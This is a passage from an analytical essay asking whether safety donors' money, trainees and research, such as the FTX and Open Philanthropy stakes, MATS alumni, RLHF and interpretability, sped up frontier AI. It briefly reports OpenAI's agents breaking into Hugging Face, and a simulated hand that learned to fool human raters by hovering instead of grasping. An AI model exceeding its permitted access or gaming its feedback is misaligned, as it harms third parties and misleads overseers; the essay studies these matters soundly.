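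Google's investment gives a rough limit on how long Anthropic would have been short of money without FTX. Google invested within ten months of the FTX round. If there was an even chance that another investor would have replaced FTX, and Anthropic would otherwise have lost ten months, its expected delay was five months. If a tenth of that delay carried over to the whole field, FTX brought AI forward by about two weeks, and if half did, by about two and a half months. Ten months is probably too long, since Anthropic could have cut its spending and kept going. But Google may have wanted to invest only because of models that Anthropic had built with FTX's money, so the delay could also have been longer.

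FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, so an investor with no special interest in safety ended up with much of the stake after all. But Anthropic had received FTX's cash two years earlier, when that money was far harder to replace.

### What the investors got in return

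FTX seems to have gained no influence from its investment, because Anthropic gave it non-voting shares and no board seat. Moskovitz had a little more influence as a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was a full director until 2024. Directors can ask questions and slow down decisions, and outsiders rarely learn when they do, so Muehlhauser may have achieved more than the public record shows.

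However, Anthropic's founders still hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes after the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They have a majority, so a worried minority shareholder can persuade them but can't outvote them.

Tallinn has described his stakes in AI companies as a way to raise safety concerns from the inside. By 2023 he had come to doubt that this worked. He told Semafor that Anthropic cared more about safety than its rivals did but was still dealing with something dangerous, and that he wasn't sure it or anyone else should be. This is a serious admission from the man who led Anthropic's first funding round, but he didn't quite say that he should have kept his money. He could doubt that anyone should build such systems and still prefer that a careful company be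 among those that do.

Moskovitz was blunter in a statement that The New York Times published on the day of the listing. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the statement, in which he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down. He would not have had to make this request through a newspaper if his stake had given him much influence over Anthropic's pace.

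### Whether a careful lab slowed the race

Anthropic's founders justified building frontier models by arguing that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems to study them. In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should therefore stay close to the state of the art, but shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations had, or stir up excitement about giant models.

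For a while Anthropic kept to this plan. It trained an early version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a commercial race began without Anthropic. Claude went on sale in March 2023. Holding it back may have delayed the race by some months, which is a real benefit, but it couldn't stop another lab from starting one.

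Anthropic also influenced its rivals' rules. In September 2023 it published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the precautions it would require before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic wasn't the only influence, since the three documents differ and governments were also pressing the labs for commitments. Still, this is the best evidence that a safety-minded lab can influence the others, and an outside critic could hardly have had the same effect by writing a report.

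Competition can also influence the careful lab. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause under certain conditions, explaining that if it held back alone, it would lose ground to less responsible developers. That may be true, but any lab that believes it is the most careful can use the same argument to keep going, and several labs may believe this at once. Ben Hoffman's 2017 warning about OpenAI and DeepMind also applies here.

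By late 2026 Anthropic was far from the small research group its founders had described. Dina reported that it ended its first week of trading worth $1.6 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised to employees and others, and that only six American companies were worth more. Its public offering raised $91.6 billion. Chip and technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. In the third quarter Anthropic made $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier, so it can pay for larger models from its sales as well as from investors' money.

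A company of Anthropic's size gives its rivals a strong reason to hurry, whatever its founders intended. Its net effect depends on what the same people would have done without it. Most of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI and worked on its next models, so their leaving slowed one leading lab while creating another. Those effects may have roughly cancelled out in 2021 and 2022. They can't have done so in 2026, when Anthropic raised more money in a single day than OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations in its whole early history. On balance, Anthropic has probably made the race faster. Whether it has also made the race safer depends on how much its research and policies have changed other labs' behaviour, and evidence on that is still limited.

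Early investors could have foreseen part of this. They knew that a frontier lab needs more and more money for computing power and usually has to sell products to raise it. They had seen OpenAI create a for-profit company for that reason. They couldn't have known that Anthropic would become one of the most valuable companies in the world, or that a chatbot would set off the race. But a donor who wanted to avoid speeding up AI had more reason to be cautious about a new lab in 2021 than Open Philanthropy had in 2017.

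### Whether the profits repay the harm

The New York Times reported, in the article that Jacobine excerpted, that Moskovitz's stake is now worth billions of dollars. He and Tuna transferred the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. Tallinn's stake has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz.

Defenders can argue that these gains make up for whatever harm the investments did. One well-documented stake shows how large such gains can be. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Sound Ventures, the venture firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $435 million in Anthropic and now holds shares worth about $7 billion, or sixteen times what it paid. A donor who did equally well with $10 million would have $160 million to spend on safety.

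The argument is strongest when displacement is complete, meaning that Anthropic would have raised the same money from someone else. The investment then did no harm, and all the profit goes to someone who will spend it on reducing risk instead of to an indifferent investor. The shares also act as a hedge for the donor, because they will be worth a lot if AI progress is fast and the danger is greatest, and little if progress stalls and safety work is less urgent.

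When an investment only partly displaces other funding, it does some harm. To make up for that harm, donors must actually spend the profit, and it must buy enough safety to offset the time that the investment took away. Money that arrives in 2026 also can't buy the years of growth that the field has missed. The harm falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to the investment, while the donor alone decides how to spend the profit.

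The early investors' gains are small compared with those of Anthropic's founders and employees. Each of the seven founders holds shares worth about $20 billion, for a total of roughly $142 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The pledges come to about $114 billion. They were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price before the listing, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its own shares, KQED reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). Employees held stock options and other equity worth close to $250 billion at the offering price, Cameron found, and some of them will give part of it away.

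If the founders gave 1% of their pledged wealth to AI safety each year, the field would receive about $1.1 billion annually, twice what the main funders gave in 2025. But the pledges aren't binding, and Anthropic describes them as revocable in its filing. The founders also haven't promised any particular share to AI safety, and they may prefer to fund global health or scientific research. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His forecast covers all kinds of charity and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

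The founders' money exists because Anthropic does, and none of it counts as a return on displacement, since the founders didn't take an indifferent investor's place. Anyone who credits Tallinn and Moskovitz with the founders' pledges must assume that Anthropic needed the two investors' help to get started, and must then also hold them partly responsible for whatever Anthropic did to speed up AI.

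### Funding that depends on the labs

A different objection applies even if the profits are large and the donors keep their word. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on the day Anthropic listed, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. Effective altruists supply much of the money for AI safety. If that money comes to be held largely in shares of frontier labs, the people who are supposed to check the labs will depend on the labs' success for their funding.

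The dependence could do damage even if nobody behaves badly. A research group might get most of its budget from donors who work at Anthropic or made their fortunes there. It could study how to test new models more accurately, which the company would find useful, or it could argue for a legal limit on how much computing power a lab may use, which would lower the value of its donors' shares. Donors tend to fund work they find sensible, and people who have spent years at an AI company may not find it sensible to stop the company, so groups that share their view will grow faster than others.

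Independent scrutiny already matters in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reported. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on what frontier labs are worth. This overstates how much Redwood's grant depends on the labs' value, because the fortune behind Coefficient Giving began with Facebook. The conclusion is more convincing as a forecast, since the new fortunes from Anthropic are far larger than anything the field has had before.

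Share prices also move quickly. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock fell by 8.5%, Dina reported. The shares that the seven founders have pledged lost about $11 billion in value that day, roughly twenty times what the main AI safety funders gave in all of 2025. Donors don't cut their giving because of one bad day, but a long slump would reduce funding for every organisation that relies on the same fortunes. A serious accident could cause such a slump, and budgets for investigating accidents would then shrink when they were most needed. The hedge against fast progress pays out if AI companies prosper, but not if one of them does something disastrous and its investors sell.

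Moskovitz owned a large stake in Anthropic and has publicly told the company to slow down, so a stake in a lab doesn't always keep an investor quiet. But his case is unusual because he was already rich, had already given the shares away, and doesn't work for Anthropic. Giving the shares away removed his personal profit, but the nonprofit that received them still gains when Anthropic's price rises, unless it has sold them. His spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold the shares or which groups it supports.

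Donors could reduce the influence of their AI investments on their grantmaking. They could sell their shares early and put the proceeds into something unrelated to AI, make long grants that a group keeps whatever it concludes, or let people outside the industry choose the recipients. But selling early means giving up further gains, and outsiders may know less about which research is good. The test of whether investments influence grants will be how donors with Anthropic money respond when a group that has called for binding limits on Anthropic asks them to renew its grant.

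## People and research that passed from safety to capabilities

Besides giving the labs money, safety donors paid to train researchers, advised people on which jobs to take, and funded research that anyone could read. Some of those people went on to work on capabilities, and capabilities researchers used some of the findings.

A researcher who moves to a capabilities team stops doing safety work, so safety research loses the labor that capabilities research gains. A published finding stays available to safety researchers, but any lab can use it too, including labs the donor would never have funded.

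### Safety-minded staff at OpenAI

Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at Redwood Research, guessed in July 2023 that OpenAI staff with effective altruist or longtermist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.) He was replying to Remmelt's question about early funding for the labs, and he thought the $30 million grant had a tiny effect by comparison.

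Greenblatt admitted that his figure was higher than those of other people he talked to, and that most of these staff would have worked at OpenAI even without the grant. The grant therefore can't be blamed for the whole speed-up. If it accounted for a tenth of the effect, by making OpenAI look respectable to people worried about AI risk, it would be responsible for between 18 days and three and a half months, probably more than the cash achieved.

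Nick Laing, who had been pressing Greenblatt about the grant, was surprised that hiring altruists instead of other engineers could make so much difference. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers came because they worried about AI risk. If the lab could have replaced each of them with someone 80% as productive, they add about 4% to its output, or two weeks of progress a year. At that rate, they would need more than 12 years to speed up the lab by six months, and longer to speed up the whole field by that much. Greenblatt's estimate makes sense only if a few of them were close to irreplaceable.

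The safety-minded people most likely to have sped up AI are those who worked on GPT-3, including Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him to found Anthropic. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released a language model of about the same size in August 2021, more than a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, and it already knew that the approach worked. So the GPT-3 team may well have been six months ahead of anyone else. But many of its members had no connection with effective altruism, and OpenAI's leaders already wanted to spend much more on computing power. Google had also built a large chatbot, Meena, by January 2020. Without the safety-minded staff, a model like GPT-3 might have arrived some months later, but a delay of three years is hard to believe.

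Greenblatt still thought it was probably good on balance that these people worked at OpenAI, because they gained influence there and did safety work, but he didn't think their capabilities work was good in itself. As an example of that influence, another commenter pointed to OpenAI's recent promise to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on research into controlling superintelligent AI. Will Aldred replied that the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 would be less than 0.1% of what it would have in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

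### How donors influence careers

A donor's endorsement can draw people to a lab even if the donor doesn't pay their salaries. A researcher who wanted to reduce AI risk in 2017 and saw that the field's largest funder had joined OpenAI's board could easily have concluded that a job there would help. Greenblatt considered this implicit endorsement the main possible downside of the grant.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funds, explicitly recommended jobs at frontier labs, and its job board at one time included capabilities jobs at OpenAI. The usual reasoning was that a young engineer could learn valuable skills in such a job and move to safety work later. Some did, but others presumably stayed because they liked the work and the pay.

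There is good evidence that this kind of funding changes careers. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that pays for training, events and career advice, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, with no suggested answers to choose from. A university group appeared on 25% of the lists and 80,000 Hours on 20%, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded.

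Bergal warned that the team had found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may be inclined to mention a funder's projects when the funder is asking. The survey was also designed to find people who had ended up in useful work, so it would tend to miss someone who attended the same university group as a respondent and then went to build larger models. It shows that donors can steer people, but not how many went somewhere the donors didn't intend.

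Neel Nanda's career shows the effect donors intended. He expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as weird and vague. An effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours changed his mind, and after three internships he joined Anthropic to do safety research, studying how neural networks work internally. He now does safety research at Google DeepMind. In his case, donors drew a talented person away from finance, not from a safety organisation.

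### What trainees go on to do

In 2024 the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they have bad goals), and another 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

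That last figure is probably too low. Two more alumni who chose "capabilities" replied after the cutoff for the statistics, and counting them raises the share to about 4%. Around 85 alumni hadn't replied by the cutoff, and people who have left safety work may be less eager to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capabilities, the true share would be roughly 11%.

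The categories also depend on how people see their own work. Of the three alumni who chose "capabilities", one was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. Both clearly belong in the category, because pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. But the third was helping start-ups that aim to make AI safer. Someone who makes a commercial chatbot follow instructions better might just as easily choose "alignment".

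A later figure comes from a commenter on Bergal's post who called MATS graduates "our alumni". The commenter said that career data collected over time show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. That ratio is far lower than the 2024 survey's, which implies about 56 to one.

| Evidence | Share in safety | Share in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, 72 replies | 78% | 1.4% |
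| Same survey, with two late replies | Not reported | About 4% |
| Career data, eight to one | About 80%, by MATS's own count | About 10%, by calculation |

MATS counts 446 fellows over four years, so the last row implies about 360 people in safety work and 45 in capabilities work. A 2025 MATS survey got 123 replies, but it can't improve on this estimate because it recorded where people worked but not what they did there. Engaged and successful alumni were also the most likely to reply.

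Even 45 people would be too high an estimate of the spillover, because some of them would have built AI systems anyway, since MATS attracts people who are already good at machine learning. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that without MATS they might have stayed in an engineering job, and another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research. The second was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

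How much a capabilities hire offsets a safety hire is a separate question. Another commenter under Bergal's post imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that sent 500 graduates to each side. The ratio would improve from ten to one to seven to one, but the capabilities side would also have 5% more people. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's worth would take about 11 and a half months. Safety researchers would still do about 43% more work before AI reached any given level, but a legislature that needs a fixed number of months to pass a law would have less time.

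The commenter who gave the eight-to-one figure went much further and guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. If that is right, almost any training programme looks excellent. But the number is a personal judgement, and others in the field would choose a very different one.

### Epoch AI's founders and two Anthropic employees

A few departures can matter a lot without showing up in average outcomes. In 2022 Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 he and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise people's jobs. Its stated aim is to automate the entire economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called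 Besiroglu a traitor.

Open Philanthropy never funded Mechanize, but it had paid for years in which the founders learned how AI progress works and built their reputations, both of which are useful to a company. The founders don't accept that they are doing harm, and in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) they complained that their critics share no standard argument that anyone could answer. A funder that hires people for their skill at forecasting AI can't assume they will always share its view of what the forecasts imply. Mechanize probably sped up AI less than its ambitions suggest, because other start-ups were already selling similar training material to the labs.

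Jacob Coxon turned against capabilities work after three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

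The news reports don't connect Coxon's career with safety donors, so he isn't an example of spillover, but his resignation thread helps explain how it can happen. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Someone who joins a lab because they worry about AI can therefore end up speeding up its development while still worried.

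Joe Carlsmith had thought about this danger before he took a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled that he had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and had led a team there that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. His new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work and that he would learn a great deal by seeing a lab from the inside.

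Carlsmith believed that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because a careful lab can set an example in testing, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision to join depended on it, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. He agreed that too many people in the safety field were already going to Anthropic, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

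He also put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought the only good reason to try to build superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway. He explained this partly so that people wouldn't mistake his new job for an endorsement of everything the company does. His explanation was unusually candid, but many people will learn only that a senior researcher left the largest safety funder for a frontier lab. Because his job was to shape Claude's character, even success would make the product better as well as safer.

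### Whether the labs count against the field

The creation of a new lab matters far more than a few dozen trainees taking capabilities jobs. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to work on catastrophic risks. If the three labs count, the commenter wrote, such efforts have probably been "strongly net negative to date", but the commenter wasn't sure that they should count.

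Oliver Habryka replied that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the harms. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which closed one of its own programmes over similar doubts. If the labs count as a harm, he argued, then the benefits must include a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and a community that people now turn to when they want to understand what is going on. He thought these benefits could outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was strongly negative.

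Habryka has long taken the acceleration seriously. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quoted a comment, credited to him and Ben Pace, that effective altruists and their allies had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The comment also expressed a preference, with considerable uncertainty, for a world without any of the three labs.

Bergal largely agreed with Habryka's method but was more optimistic. She doubted that the acceleration was large, or that society would have used much of the extra time to prepare. She thought a world without this movement would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expected future spillover to matter much less than past spillover, because people with no interest in catastrophic risks now bring so much money and talent to AI.

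Her point about the future is convincing. One more engineer made a bigger difference to a small lab in 2018 than one more makes now to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Her claim about the past is harder to check, and she has an interest in the answer because her team funds this work. Her post lists several ways this work can do harm, such as giving power to people who misuse it, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of how badly things can go. Speeding up AI isn't on the list, and she addressed it only when commenters brought it up.

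Habryka is right that critics can't count the labs and leave out everything else the movement did. But donors could have paid for books, conferences and independent research without encouraging anyone to join a lab. Habryka thinks he can predict which kinds of programme will turn out badly by asking whether they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or to places that reward them for helping others understand it. If this simple test works, funders could have used it to avoid much of the spillover without spending less. It would not have been perfect, since Epoch AI would probably have passed.

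### How human feedback became part of ChatGPT

The clearest case of research spillover began with a problem in controlling AI. Programs that learn by trial and error need a score to maximise, but for many tasks nobody can write down a good one. For example, a backflip is very hard to define in terms of a robot's joint angles, even though people can easily recognise one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind let people supply the score by making comparisons. The method repeats three steps:

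1. The program tries things out, and a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair.
2. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives every clip a score.
3. The first program practises to get higher scores from the reward model. The person then compares new clips, which improves the reward model further.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If clip A has score a and clip B has score b, then

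P(the person prefers A) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that the person chooses either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

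The researchers also saw how the method can fail. People rewarded a simulated hand for appearing to grasp an object, so it learned to hover between the object and the camera instead of grasping it.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2019 its researchers used human comparisons to change the style of a small language model's writing, and in 2020 they used such comparisons to train models to summarise text. In early 2022 they released InstructGPT. Workers first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Other workers ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that scored answers. It then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.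 OpenAI used almost the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

Safety researchers developed a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made one model more useful than another over a hundred times its size. Other companies soon adopted RLHF for their own chatbots.

Eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system starts with people judging what it does, and that researchers had to get this working before trying anything harder, such as having AI systems help people judge. He thought that imitation alone would have worked nearly as well for products at the time, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway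 as it became more valuable. He also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more sudden. He didn't claim that all work on RLHF helps with safety.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* made a more specific version of the post's argument. The commenter wrote that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. He would therefore have found RLHF or something equally good without help from safety researchers, according to the commenter.

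A critic in the same discussion replied that ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product to date and had done the most to attract investment. The critic found it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment, but guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be only 2–5% of one year's total. Safety researchers would be responsible for a fraction of that, since ChatGPT also needed a strong underlying model.

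OpenAI's own tests partly support Christiano. Models that only imitated the workers' examples beat plain GPT-3, though by less than models that also learned from rankings. OpenAI could therefore have released a decent chatbot in 2022 without RLHF. It might have been ruder, less reliable and less popular, and the race that followed might have started some months later. A delay of years seems unlikely, because many capable people were looking for ways to make language models useful.

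If, as Christiano argues, others would soon have invented the method, his work did little harm, but it also did little for safety beyond giving safety researchers a head start. A commenter on Bergal's post worried that methods which keep today's systems in line, but may not work on much smarter ones, make it possible to sell more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. The commenter used to believe that work of this kind mostly backfires, but now holds a milder view.

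### Interpretability, hard tests and safety benchmarks

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. Their findings can speed up AI progress by helping people build better networks.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of a small mechanism inside language models. When "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and predicts the word that followed it, "Potter". Later that year, researchers at Stanford used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative that required less computation than the transformer, the standard design for language models, whose computing needs rise steeply as texts get longer. They found that existing alternatives did badly on a test of this copying skill, and designed a component that could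 do it. A small model that combined the component with parts of a transformer predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

So a safety team's discovery helped people build better language models. The gain was probably small, because the Stanford researchers also used an older memory test that did not come from Anthropic, and the best-known chatbots of the next few years were still transformers. The discovery is also useful for checking what a model is doing.

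Developers can also benefit from tests of what AI can do. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with the solutions. OpenAI had promised Epoch verbally that it would not train on them. Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

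Even a company that keeps such a promise can learn a lot from a hard test. It can train two versions of a model, see which one solves more problems, and keep the better method. Safety donors didn't pay for FrontierMath, but they had supplied most of Epoch's other funding, so they helped create an organisation that could recruit dozens of mathematicians. OpenAI could have afforded to recruit them itself, so Epoch probably saved it little more than time and trouble.

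Donors might hope to avoid these problems by funding only work that improves a model's score on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) examined whether such scores measure safety at all. They ran dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and combined the results into one capability score per model. They checked how closely the scores on each safety test correlated with that capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rank the models in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

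Many safety tests turned out to largely measure capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, as did scores on a popular test of moral judgement. Other tests did not show this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, in which knowing less counts as safer.

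A donor who pays for better TruthfulQA scores may thus be paying for gains that larger models would bring anyway. But the correlation doesn't prove that work on truthfulness speeds up AI. More capable models may have learned more facts, and a researcher could still find a way to make a model more honest without making it more capable. The study's advice was to prefer tests whose scores don't improve automatically as models get more capable. Donors could have followed that advice before 2024, because it only required comparing safety scores across models of different sizes.

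### Safety work that a company would have paid for

Safety research can also help capabilities by saving a company money, even if it contains no useful ideas for making AI stronger. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in September 2026 that safety work has commercial value because it protects a company's reputation and prevents accidents that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. By this reasoning, a company that cares only about profit will keep spending on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

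Suppose that a company plans to spend $100 million on making its models refuse harmful requests, and that donors pay for $10 million worth of the same work. The company can then cut its own safety budget to $90 million and spend the other $10 million on capabilities, so the world gets the same amount of safety work and slightly faster AI. A safety researcher who joins the company can have the same effect by accepting less pay than the company would have given someone else for the same job.

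The writer thought safety work at companies may still be useful, because people who care about catastrophe may do it better than people who only want good test results, and some companies may spend more on safety than profit requires. The argument also barely applies to work that no company would pay for, such as campaigning for stricter laws or finding ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. The writer recommended that donors fund more of both.

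The argument applies much better to 2026 than to the early years. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, companies had strong commercial reasons to invest in safety. Before ChatGPT, they had few products to protect, and the writer thought that donors had rarely made this mistake for most of the field's history. Even if donors had covered all of the roughly $32 million that four leading companies were thought to spend each year on their safety teams, the companies would have saved only about one four-hundredth of what Microsoft put into OpenAI.

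## How much harm a faster pace does

Estimates of how much early safety funding sped up AI run from a few days, for the cash in the OpenAI grant, to the three years that Greenblatt allowed could be due to OpenAI's safety-minded staff. The harm also depends on how much people would have reduced the risk in the time lost, so even three years could matter little, and a few days could matter a good deal.

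### What people could do with more time

Carlsmith gave the basic argument in a 2026 essay on slowing AI down. At each stage of AI development, researchers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, and if they run out of time at any stage, they fail. AI systems that do safety research could speed up the work, but they would need time too.

Money can't always replace time, because some research has to happen in order. Ten teams can test ten ideas at once, but a team that wants to build on the result of an experiment has to wait for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stress the need for such serial effort on the book's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*

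Legislatures have even less time to catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a law that takes three years to pass may be out of date when it takes effect.

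When capabilities grow at a steady exponential rate, a small early push doesn't compound into a large one. If capabilities double every year and a grant moves the field forward by one day, every later level of capability also arrives one day early. A push compounds only if it raises the growth rate, as ChatGPT probably did by drawing investors into the field.

Faster progress also has benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that people alive today would gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial danger from AI is very high. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom overestimates the yearly risk of death, and that leaving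 out future generations is a glaring moral omission. If future generations count, a modest delay that makes extinction less likely is easier to justify.

### Research that needs capable models

Amodei thinks extra time was worth very little until recently. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. In his view, models couldn't yet act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack, so studying how to align them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He expected research on AI risk to increase radically as systems became dangerous, because researchers could then study real failures in the lab.

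This shows that safety researchers need capable models, but not that they need them sooner. If every model arrives a month earlier, researchers get no extra time to study each one before its more dangerous successor arrives. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also overstated, because safety researchers developed RLHF and discovered induction heads using far weaker systems than today's. He also had a commercial reason to oppose a pause in 2023, since Anthropic had just started selling Claude.

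### Unused computing power

Slower progress now might cause faster progress later. Suppose the computing power that a lab can afford doubles every year. If nobody trained a larger model for three years, the first lab to resume could immediately use eight times as much computing power, and AI might make three years' worth of progress in a few months. Governments and researchers would have less time to adjust to each new level. People in the field call the gap between what labs have built and what they could quickly build an "overhang".

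Christiano applied the idea to language model agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out a task in steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models in 2023. If they spent only millions on agents, he thought, they would leave easy improvements lying around like "dry tinder", ready for the moment when investment rose. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, though he had sympathy for estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety research as a day in 2023. The net loss from one day of acceleration is then

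1 − (share of the day given back × relative value of a later day)

With Christiano's two guesses, the loss is 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0. If progress gives nothing back, the world loses the whole day. If it gives back 0.9 of a day, the world gains (0.9 × 2) − 1 = 0.8 of a day. The range he found reasonable therefore includes both clear harm and clear benefit. He was ambivalent, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

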